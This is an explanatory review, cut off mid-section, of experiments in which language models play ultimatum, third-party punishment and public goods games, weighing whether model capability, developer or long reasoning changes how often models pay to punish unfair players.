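# How language models punish and excuse rule violations, and whether this changes with capability

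## What does it mean for a language model to enforce a norm, and how is it measured?

A norm is a shared rule about how members of a group ought to act, such as splitting money fairly or paying into a common fund. A sanction is a penalty or reward that one person gives another for how they acted, and a punishment is a penalty. Much everyday enforcement happens without police or courts, when group members punish each other for breaking rules. Economists have studied this in the laboratory since the 1980s with games in which players divide real money and can spend some of it to punish each other. Researchers have now put large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the same games. They measure how often a model punishes, whom it punishes and what makes it punish less, and they compare weaker models with stronger ones.

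The games measure enforcement through costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. A model that gives up 5 of its 10 points to wipe out the earnings of a player who made an unfair split has enforced the norm within the game, whereas writing that the split is wrong only expresses an opinion. The points are only numbers in a prompt, and nobody pays the model at the end. Researchers treat the choice as a sign of what a model would do as an agent with a real budget, but the games do not test that inference.

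A researcher gives the model the rules as text, asks for a move, calculates the payoffs and, in a repeated game, includes the results in the next prompt. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran groups of seven model players for 15 rounds. Each player saw its own decisions from the previous five rounds and anonymised figures for the others, and the prompts did not suggest what a player should do or aim for. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model "agents" with 1,159 adults. The agents were all runs of the same four models, so the sample of models is small.

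Economists often write a norm as a cost that a person feels for falling short of it. In the version that Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, take from earlier work, a player's utility is

$$u_i = x_i - \gamma_i \left[\max(0,\; c^* - c_i)\right]^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the player's material payoff, $c_i$ is how much the player cooperates, $c^*$ is the level of cooperation the norm requires, and $\gamma_i$ is how much the player minds falling short of it. The term in square brackets is the shortfall, which is zero for anyone who meets or exceeds the norm. Because the shortfall is squared, a large violation counts far more than a small one. A player whose $\gamma_i$ is zero cares only about the payoff, so only a penalty that lowers $x_i$ will change what that player does.

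### Who pays for enforcement

Punishing a violator helps everyone who gains from better behaviour afterwards, including those who put no resources into the punishment. Each member of the group therefore does best when somebody else punishes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, in which members choose whether to give up their own resources to enforce the norm, as well as whether to follow it.

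*Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007), a review of research on human cooperation, describes how punishment can die out over many generations. Suppose nearly everyone in a population contributes to the common good and punishes those who do not. A newcomer who contributes but never punishes does as well as the rest when there are no cheats, and slightly better when one appears, because the newcomer avoids the cost of imposing a fine. Such people spread until too few punishers remain to keep cheats from spreading, and the cheats then replace both contributors and punishers. Punishing the non-punishers runs into the same problem, since someone has to pay for that too, and experiments up to 2007 had found no evidence that people do it.

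People punish even players they will never meet again, though by this reasoning a self-interested player should never do so. The games below measure how much people punish.

### Punishment by the injured party and by an observer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Refusing 2 pounds out of 10 costs the responder 2 pounds and the proposer 8, so refusal is a form of costly punishment. A lower offer costs the responder less to refuse, and the refusal costs the proposer more. Sigmund reports that in modern societies about two-thirds of offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, and that responders usually refuse the few offers below 20%.

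A refusal is second-party punishment, meaning costly punishment by the player the violation harmed. It is ambiguous evidence about norms, because a person who has just lost money may only want to retaliate. Third-party punishment, which is costly punishment by an observer the violation did not harm, removes that motive. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) designed the experiments in *Third-party punishment and social norms* for this reason. They added an observer to the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the recipient has no say. The dictator held 100 points and could give up to 50 to a recipient who had none. The observer held 50 points and could spend them on "deduction points", each of which took 3 points from the dictator. The instructions never used the word "punish".

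Roughly 60% of the 22 observers punished the dictator at each transfer below an even split. On average, observers spent 14 points to punish a dictator who gave nothing, which cut the dictator's total by 42 points. They took about 8.4 points for each 10 a dictator held back, so giving less was still slightly profitable. In a further experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher compared observers directly with injured recipients. Recipients took about 13.6 points for each 10 held back, and observers took about 6.2. Only punishment by recipients, whether out of anger or a sense of fairness, made a selfish split unprofitable.

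Fehr and Fischbacher also had observers watch a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each held 10 points and could keep them or send them to the other, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. Of the 24 observers, 11 punished a player who kept the points while the partner sent theirs. Only 5 punished when both players kept their points, and they punished lightly. The observers treated keeping the points as a lesser offence when the partner had done it too. The partner's conduct was therefore a mitigating factor, which is a fact about a violation that gives a reason to punish it less. Other examples are accident, need, provocation and apology.

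Liu and colleagues gave models a simplified version of the third-party game. One player divides 30 points. The observer, who holds 10, sees the split and a price between 0 and 9 points, then either accepts the split or pays the price to cut the divider's earnings to zero. Punishment is free when the price is 0, so those trials don't test costly punishment, but they provide a baseline for measuring how much higher prices deter the observer.

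### The public goods game

In a public goods game each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it out equally, whatever each player paid in. A free rider is a player who takes a share while contributing little or nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the standard payoff for player $i$ as

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

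where $e$ is the number of tokens each player starts with, $c_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, $N$ is the number of players and $\alpha$ is the multiplier, which lies between 1 and $N$. The first term is what the player keeps and the second is the player's share of the fund. A token that a player contributes brings that player back only $\alpha/N$ of a token, which is less than one. Keeping everything is therefore always the better choice for the individual, although the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

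Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and contributions to a shared fund are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so that each token in the fund returns 0.4 to every player. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens, the fund holds 60 and pays 24 to each player, so the three cooperators end with 24 and the free rider with 44. These two payoffs also appear in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 German students.

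A second stage then lets players pay to fine each other. The free rider would have earned 32 tokens by contributing, 12 fewer than by free riding, so a fine must exceed 12 to make free riding the worse choice. In most experiments, each token a punisher spends removes 3 from the target. Spending 4 tokens would remove exactly 12 and leave the free rider indifferent, so punishers must spend 5 tokens to deter free riding.

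| Outcome | The three other players | The fourth player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 each | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | 20 | 80 |
| The fourth player free rides, no fine | 24 each | 44 | 116 |
| The fourth player free rides, one player spends 5 tokens on a fine | 24, 24 and 19 | 29 | 96 |

The lone punisher ends with 19 tokens, less than the 20 that everyone would have had if nobody had contributed. If the group breaks up after one round, the punisher gets nothing back for the 5 tokens spent on the fine. If the group stays together and the free rider starts contributing, each of the three others gains 8 tokens a round, including the two who paid nothing to punish. The fine also destroys money, so it leaves the whole group poorer in that round, and only better behaviour in later rounds can make up the loss.

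Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the multiplier of 1.6 and the 1-to-3 fine. They added rewards, gave players a separate 20 tokens to spend on sanctions, and let them choose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not.

### How people play

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2002 experiment set the pattern for later work. As Sigmund describes it, groups played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six with it, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two players met twice. Nobody could gain by reforming a free rider, because the benefit would go to strangers. Contributions declined over the rounds without punishment and rose over the rounds with it. They were already higher in the first round with punishment, so the threat alone had some effect. Average income was nevertheless usually lower in the rounds with punishment,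 because fines cost both the punisher and the punished money.

The tendency to punish, and to punish meaner splits more, seems to extend well beyond European students. *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?* (Jarrett, 2006) reports on games that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in societies around the world. Willingness to punish varied a good deal between societies, but in every one people were more likely to punish a less equal split.

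Whether punishment helps a group is a separate question. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the four-player game from the worked example for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, this time in groups that stayed together. People punished free riders in every city. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. If all three group mates spent that much, a free rider would lose about 25 tokens, roughly twice what is needed to deter free riding.

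In some cities, however, people also punished those who contributed the most, which is called antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues defined it somewhat more broadly, as any punishment of a player who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some places people punished such players as harshly as they punished free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities), and average contributions when punishment was allowed ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. Melbourne students contributed an average of 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, while Athens students contributed 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. The option to punish raised cooperation in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

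Revenge probably explains a good part of this. Players who had been fined in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, although they did not know who had fined them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across a small number of places, and Herrmann and colleagues list several other possible motives, including dislike of do-gooders and a wish to make everyone conform. For comparing models with people, the variation between places matters more than its cause. Students in Boston and Athens punish differently, so a finding that a model is "human-like" depends on which humans the researchers recruited.

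### Whether people want models to do this

Norm enforcement by models matters in practice because people already ask models to negotiate, divide costs and check other people's work, and a model in such a role will sometimes have to decide whether to turn down an unfair deal. Niszczota and Antoniou tested how people feel about such refusals in two experiments with 2,658 participants. In one, 1,505 Americans rated how socially appropriate it was for a responder in the ultimatum game to refuse each possible offer from 0 to 10. The responder was either a person or a language model acting on a person's behalf, depending on the participant. Participants earned a bonus for picking the answer that most others picked, so the ratings reflect what people take to be the shared view as well as their own.

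Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant difference in how appropriate people considered a refusal from a model and one from a person, although they had expected people to grant a model less right to refuse. People rated refusals of the very lowest offers as slightly less appropriate from a model, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In the other experiment, where the model divided the money, British participants rated 8 of 11 possible splits as less appropriate from a model than from a person. People seem not to object to a model responding to an unfair offer, even where they are uneasy about it proposing the split.

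This is decent evidence for a narrow claim. Niszczota and Antoniou chose a sample large enough to detect a modest difference, but they could have missed a smaller one. Participants rated refusals without bearing the consequences, and all of them lived in two rich Western countries. The survey also leaves out fines by an outside observer and fines in a public goods game, the cases that most of the model experiments study.

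### How often and how hard

The punishment rate is the share of decisions in which a player chooses to punish. Severity is how much a punishment takes from the person punished. In Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game, about the same share of observers punished whether the dictator had given 40 points or none, but the size of the fine rose steadily as the transfer shrank. A researcher who recorded only the rate would have wrongly concluded that people treat a slightly mean split and a grossly mean one alike.

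Averages can also hide the difference between how many people punish and how heavily they do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, observers spent an average of 3.35 points on punishing a player who had exploited a partner. The 11 who punished spent an average of 7.31 points, and the other 13 spent nothing. Twice as many people punishing half as heavily would have produced the same overall average. Another measure is the share of people who ever punish. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports a public goods experiment in which 83 of 116 participants (72%) punished at least once. That share depends on how many chances they had to punish, so it is not a rate per decision.

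Many of the games that researchers use with models cannot measure severity. In the ultimatum game, the offer fixes the size of the penalty. In the game that Liu and colleagues used, punishment always takes everything, so a model could not fine a 16–14 split lightly. Liu and colleagues write at one point that the models "imposed more severe punishment" than people did, but they recorded more frequent punishment, not harsher punishment. An all-or-nothing choice also hides partial excuses. If a model would halve a fine after an apology, the effect of the apology shows up only when it changes the decision from punishing to not punishing. The public goods game does let a player choose the size of a fine, but the summary figure that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report for each model is a ratio of punishment to reward, and a reader cannot work out the rate or the severity of punishment from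 it.

### What "more capable" means

Researchers who ask whether stronger models punish differently have used at least four measures of strength. Benchmark score is how well a model does on standard tests, for instance in mathematics or programming. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values inside the model, a rough measure of its size. Release generation is how recent the model is, either among its developer's models or in the field at large. The fourth measure is whether the model is a reasoning model, meaning that its developer trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

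These measures of capability often agree, since newer models tend to score higher and most recent leading models reason at length. But score and size can conflict. A small reasoning model may beat a much larger non-reasoning model on mathematics, and a recent small model may outscore an old large one. Benchmarks also rank models differently, and a high programming score is weak evidence of how well a model judges whether a split is fair. Size often has to be guessed, because several developers do not publish parameter counts.

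Which of these researchers can tell apart depends on the models they compare. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which vary only how much the same model reasons before it answers. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than their broader comparison between reasoning and traditional models, which also differ in size, developer and date.

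Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which they class as foundation models, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The two DeepSeek models are useful to compare because the company built R1 on the same base as V3, with the same number of parameters. GPT-3.5 is the only old model, so any conclusion about older models depends on it alone. It differs from DeepSeek-R1 in generation, benchmark scores, reasoning training and developer, so comparing those two models can't separate the effects of these differences.

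## Do more capable models punish more or less often?

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, compared punishment and capability most directly. They had 1,017 people and ten models play the same third-party punishment game, then compared each model's punishment rate with its score on a hard exam. They concluded that punishment first rises and then falls as models improve, with mid-level models punishing far more often than people do and the strongest models punishing less than those in the middle. Their data support a simpler interpretation at least as well. Some developers' models punish much more than others', and among models from the same developer, the higher-scoring one punishes less. Both interpretations rest on only ten data points, one or two of which are probably wrong.

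### The FairMindSim experiment

FairMindSim, the set-up Lei and colleagues used, is nearly the same game as Liu and colleagues'. A divider splits 30 points with a recipient, and an observer with 10 points can spend some of them to take everything from the divider. Each observer plays 60 rounds. The observer must spend between 1 and 9 points to punish, depending on the round, and the splits range from 15–15 to almost nothing for the recipient. In one round, for example, the divider keeps 19 points and gives 11, and the observer can spend 3 points to punish. In another, the divider keeps 17 and gives 13, and punishing takes 6 points.

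The human participants were 24 years old on average, and 82% came from China. They played the game and filled in questionnaires on autistic traits, emotional reactivity, depression, sensitivity to injustice, and how far they favour others' interests over their own. Lei and colleagues turned the answers into personas for the models. One persona was a 22-year-old man from Guangdong who tends to put collective well-being first, and the prompt listed his score on each questionnaire next to the average. The model played the game in character and rated how pleasant and intense its feelings were before and after each choice.

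This design matches the models to the people they are compared with, but it also means the game partly measures how a model plays a role. The instructions told the model to forget that it was an AI and said its decisions must reflect its "Conscientiousness and Prosocial values". In the published example, the prompt for each round also labelled the split, for instance as "an unfair distribution". A model that takes this wording as a hint to punish will punish often, even if it would rarely do so without the hint.

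The personas probably matter a good deal. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that model agents without distinct personas punished 100% of the time in another third-party punishment game. If a persona can move a model from always punishing to sometimes punishing, a difference between two models in FairMindSim may come from how closely each follows the persona. Chance variation is a much smaller concern, because when Lei and colleagues reran six of the models with the randomness in their answers turned off, no punishment rate changed by as much as 0.01.

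Lei and colleagues define the punishment rate over only the rounds with an unfair split, but their results describe it as an average over all 60 rounds, which include fair splits. If 10 of the 60 rounds were fair and a player punished in 21 of the other 50, the rate would be 0.42 by the definition and 0.35 over all rounds. Switching between the two would scale every player's rate by the same factor, as long as nobody punishes an even split, so the models should stay in the same order. However, not knowing which version was used makes the rates harder to compare with those from other experiments.

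Lei and colleagues measured capability with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The scores below are for the questions that need no image.

| Player | Exam score | Punishment rate | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.35 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.7% | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 26.3% | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 26.3% (doubtful) | 0.20 | −0.15 |
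| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 22.1% | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 21.8% (doubtful) | 0.71 | +0.36 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 15.4% | 0.58 | +0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 14.0% | 0.79 | +0.44 |
| Qwen3 Instruct (Alibaba) | 11.8% | 0.83 | +0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 7.9% | 0.36 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5.0% | 0.44 | +0.09 |

Models playing the same characters in the same game differed widely in how often they punished. Over 60 rounds, Qwen3 Instruct punished about 50 times and Gemini 3 Pro about 8 times, compared with about 21 times for people.

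### Is there a rise and then a fall?

Lei and colleagues see two phases in these figures. Mid-level models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 pair punish much more often than humans do. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the models being able to spot violations but lacking the deeper reasoning needed to weigh mitigating factors. Models that score above about 25% on the exam move closer to human leniency, which they call a "convergence of restraint".

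The figures are better evidence that higher-scoring models show restraint than that they punish as humans do. Gemini 3 Pro, the highest scorer, is as far below the human rate as Qwen3 Thinking is above it. The closest match to people is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the second-lowest score of the ten, and GPT-5 is the next closest. The three models above the 25% threshold punish at rates from 0.13 to 0.33, so they have hardly converged. A low rate is also ambiguous, because an observer who cared only about keeping the 10 points would never punish.

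Only three models lie above the threshold, so there is little evidence for the second phase. Lei and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.56 between exam score and punishment rate, meaning that models with higher exam scores tended to punish less often. They call this significant, but with ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten, which doesn't meet the usual standard of one in twenty.

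They also fitted a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, and found that it accounts for 51% of the variance in punishment rates ($R^2 = 0.51$). A curve with this many free parameters will always account for some of the variance in ten points. Under the standard assumptions, the probability of doing this well by chance is

$$p = (1 - R^2)^{(n-3)/2} = 0.49^{3.5} \approx 0.08$$

where $n$ is the number of models. Even this overstates the case for a rise and fall, since part of the fit comes from the general downward slope. A straight line through the same ten points accounts for 29% of the variance. The bend adds the other 22 percentage points, and a test of the bend alone gives a p-value of about 0.12.

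One of the ten points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's, also looks wrong. Lei and colleagues list two exam scores for most models, one for all questions and one for the questions without images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 13.7% on all questions and 26.3% on those without images, while no other model with both scores has a gap as large as 6 percentage points. The 26.3% figure also matches GPT-5's to four decimal places, so it is most likely a copying error. If the true score without images is near 13.7%, the rank correlation shrinks from −0.56 to about −0.28. The quadratic curve then accounts for 36% of the variance instead of 51%, and a fit that good would arise by chance about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also move from the restrained group to the middle of the score range, where the published curve peaks at a punishment rate of about 0.60, but its actual rate was 0.20.

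The rise and fall in punishment may be real, but ten models are too few to establish it. Thousands of rounds measure each model's punishment rate very precisely without increasing the number of models.

### Developer or capability?

The four models with the highest punishment rates all come from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), and average 0.73. The six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic average 0.33, and all six are below 0.50. Splitting the models into these two groups accounts for about 75% of the variance in punishment rates, compared with 51% for the quadratic curve. The comparison somewhat favors the grouping, which becomes apparent only after seeing the rates, but the grouping still leaves little variance for the curve to explain.

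The four DeepSeek and Qwen models also have middling exam scores, between 11.8% and 21.8%. They make up almost all of the high middle of the curve, while the low left-hand side is only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This pattern could arise because mid-level ability causes harsh enforcement, or because something in how DeepSeek and Alibaba train their models does. Separating the two explanations would require weak and strong models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and mid-level models from the American developers. FairMindSim includes only one clearly mid-level American model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate of 0.49 is the highest of the six American models but lower than that of any DeepSeek or Qwen model.

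Comparing models from the same developer removes part of the problem. FairMindSim happens to include exactly two models from each of five developers.

| Developer | Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model | Change in punishment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.44 | GPT-5: 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 0.36 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.49 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.13 | −0.36 |
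| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 0.79 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 0.71 | −0.08 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Instruct: 0.83 | Qwen3 Thinking: 0.58 | −0.25 |

In all five pairs, the higher-scoring model punishes less. If capability were unrelated to punishment, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. This is slightly stronger evidence than the curve provides, and the comparison holds the developer fixed.

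Comparing models from the same developer also suggests that punishment declines with capability, rather than rising and then falling. If punishment rose with capability among weaker models, a developer's mid-scoring model should punish more often than its low-scoring one. The Qwen pair fits this case, with scores of 11.8% and 15.4%, but the higher-scoring model's punishment rate is about 25 percentage points lower. The rate also drops in the Anthropic pair, which is a similar case if Claude Sonnet 4.5 really scores about 14%. The OpenAI pair is less informative because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are at opposite ends of the capability range, so a peak between them would not show.

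The DeepSeek comparison is unreliable because the paper identifies one of the models inconsistently. Its results call the higher-scoring model DeepSeek-V3.2, but the list of exact model versions at the end gives a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, two months older than the listed version of R1. If the experimenters used the March model, it was probably the weaker of the two, since DeepSeek had not trained it to reason at length. The pair would then be evidence against a decline in punishment with capability, because the weaker model punished less. That would leave four of the five pairs showing a decline, which is quite likely by chance (a p-value of about 0.38). Excluding the DeepSeek pair leaves four out of four, with a p-value of about 0.13. The within-developer pattern therefore holds wherever the data are clear, but it depends on four or five comparisons.

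The differences between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring model also vary from pair to pair. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are each from a later generation than the model they are compared with, and OpenAI also trained GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, to reason at length. The two Qwen models have the same size and release date but differ in whether Alibaba trained them to reason at length, so a difference in generation cannot explain their drop of 0.25. Paired tests of reasoning are better evidence about the effect of reasoning than this single pair. For the other developers, the newer model differs from the older one in its training data, in how the developer taught it to behave and in its exam score, and FairMindSim does not show which of these differences lowered the punishment rate.

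### Twenty-five models without personas

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much broader study, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, with 51,906 plays in all. The models had no personas, and the prompts used neutral letters in place of words such as "cooperate". Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, five times per pairing. Nine frontier models played only against the fixed strategies, once per pairing, because they cost far more to run.

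Third-party punishment is one of the 38 games, but Affonso reports no punishment rate for it. The nearest published measure is forgiveness, Affonso's term for how often a model cooperates right after the other player has defected (acted selfishly at a partner's expense). Answering defection with defection may be self-protection as much as punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it reduces the other player's payoff, but the player who does it gives up nothing in that round, so it is not costly punishment.

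Four models appear under the same name in both studies, and the two measures disagree about them.

| Model | Punishment rate in FairMindSim | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.13 | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 50.7% | 22.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most lenient observer in FairMindSim, but it almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected. DeepSeek-R1 punished in about four rounds out of five as an observer, yet after a defection it was the second most forgiving of all 25 models. Four models are too few to generalize from, but these results are a reason not to treat punitiveness as a single trait, since a model that rarely pays to punish a stranger may still retaliate sharply when it is wronged itself.

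A model's cooperation rate after a defection is a poor measure of retaliation on its own, because some models rarely cooperate at all. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.0% of the time after a defection and 2.1% of the time after cooperation, so its partner's move made almost no difference. The gap between the two rates is a better measure of how much a model withdraws cooperation in response to a defection. That gap averages 71 percentage points for the nine frontier models and 38 for the other sixteen. Among Anthropic's models, it is about 63 points for the small Haiku models and between 80 and 88 for the larger Sonnet and Opus models.

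On this measure, more capable models respond to bad behaviour more sharply, which is the opposite of the decline in FairMindSim. The two results need not conflict, because withdrawing cooperation from a defector is good strategy in a repeated game, whereas a third-party punisher gives up some of its own payoff and gets nothing back. A model that is better at protecting its own payoff would therefore withdraw cooperation more often and punish as a third party less often. The comparison between large and small models is also rough. The frontier models faced only fixed strategies, which gave them different histories to respond to, and each played too few games for precise individual estimates.

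Most of Affonso's findings about developers and generations concern cooperation itself. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the developer is the dominant influence, explaining more of the variation than size, reasoning or generation. The supporting table gives averages and ranges for each developer, but the published rates for individual models make the claim look too strong. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation, while seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine frontier models from the sixteen others accounts for 36%. Frontier models cooperated 55% of the time on average and the rest 30%, though they faced different opponents, which may explain part of the gap. Developer and size both seem to matter, but this study doesn't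 establish which matters more.

Newer model generations do not consistently cooperate more or less. Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation rates at OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and a steady rise at Google, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI sequence mixes two sizes of small model, Mini and Nano. The Mini models alone fell from 50.3% through 38.5% to 6.3%. OpenAI's full-size models also fell at first, from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, but rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's rise ended with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's frontier models stayed between 69% and 72% across versions.

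Each FairMindSim pair compares only two models, so it cannot show a reversal like the ones Affonso found at OpenAI and Google. If Affonso had tested only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3, OpenAI's larger models would have seemed to be growing less willing to cooperate, and the next version's results would have contradicted that. The fall in punishment from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the largest in the table, could also be temporary.

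### Model size within one developer

Two experiments with models that anyone can download allow a cleaner test of size. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, through a ten-round public goods game modelled on that of Herrmann and colleagues. The models belong to the same generation and family, so they differ mainly in size. Teo did not publish punishment rates, but estimated, for each model size, how much more punishment a player receives for each extra token contributed. The estimate is negative when punishment falls on free riders, as it should, and positive when players who contribute more are punished more, which is called antisocial punishment.

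The figure does not change steadily with model size. It is close to zero at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, between 0.41 and 0.62 at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion, and −0.25 at 32 billion. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors. This might be the start of an improvement with size, but the evidence is a single model, and some of the estimates are unstable. For example, the 7-billion model's figure is −0.54 in the opening round and +0.54 over the whole game. Teo treats the result as a secondary observation and draws no conclusion about size.

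Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve such models, most of them small, on a similar game in which players could spend up to 10 points on fining each of the others. The study measured the share of runs in which any player fined another, which is much coarser than a punishment rate per decision. The median across models was 97%, but the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 never fined anyone, while the 4-billion and 32-billion versions did. Again, punishment did not consistently rise or fall with model size. These results also caution against inferring from FairMindSim that Qwen models are punitive by nature, although the much larger Qwen3 Instruct had the highest punishment rate there.

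The two models that never punished may have had nobody to punish. In the version of the game without fines, groups of the 8-billion model always contributed everything and groups of the 14-billion model always contributed exactly half, so these groups probably had no free riders. But groups of the 4-billion model also contributed everything in that version, and they still paid to impose fines when they could. When copies of one model play each other, the amount of punishment depends on how they contribute as well as on how readily they punish. FairMindSim avoids this problem by showing every observer splits that the experimenters set.

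Both experiments used models far weaker than most of those in FairMindSim. Their results are evidence against a simple rule that bigger models punish less, or punish better, but they don't show how stronger models behave.

### Results from other and newer models

Other experiments also find differences between developers, but which developer's models punish more can change from one model generation to the next. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review of research on norms in language models, describes an earlier experiment in which Claude agents used costly punishment sparingly, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources as a result. In FairMindSim, Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise punished more than either Claude model, but Gemini 3 Pro punished less than both.

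All ten FairMindSim models date from 2025, so "frontier" in that study means the frontier in late 2025. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) put two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in charge of fining free riders, and they enforced contributions quite differently. But the two models come from different developers, so the difference can't be attributed to capability, and fining cost them nothing, so the result isn't evidence about costly punishment.

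## Does reasoning at length make a model punish less?

Models from different developers differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, therefore compared models from the same developer, with and without long reasoning, in three punishment games and three cooperation games. With reasoning, the OpenAI, Google and Alibaba models punished less in all three punishment games. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models punished less in one and as much or more in the other two. Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison. Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement", but their results show a consistent reduction only in cooperation.

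### What pairing controls for

Two models from the same developer share much of their training data and behavioral training, so a difference between them is more likely to come from reasoning. In this design, "more capable" means only that one model in each pair reasons at length before it answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado report that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took about 26 seconds to respond on average, compared with less than 2 seconds for GPT-4o.

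Some of the five pairs are better matched than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B each have an extended thinking mode, so Li and Shirado could test the same model with the mode off and on. The other three pairs are separate models: GPT-4o and o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Because the developer of each pair released the two models close together, Li and Shirado assume that they share training data and architecture. But OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, and the extra training that teaches a model to reason can change its behaviour in other ways.

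Even comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off does not isolate the effect of thinking longer. Developers train the model to perform well in thinking mode, so turning it on also brings in whatever habits the model learned there. The comparison is still useful because it measures the effect of turning on reasoning as the developer built it, which is the choice users have.

### The three punishment games

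Each model made a single decision in each game, and Li and Shirado repeated this 100 times. In the third-party game, the model and participants B and C each start with 100 points. B takes from C, so C loses 50 points and B gains 30. The model, which has lost nothing, can either give up 6 points to remove 30 from B or do nothing. Removing the 30 points returns B to 100.

In the second-party game, two players start with 100 points and can each give 50 to the other, which the game doubles. The prompt assigns the model a history in which it gave its 50 points and its partner gave nothing, so the model never makes that choice itself. The model now has 50 points and the partner has 200, and the model can again spend 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's.

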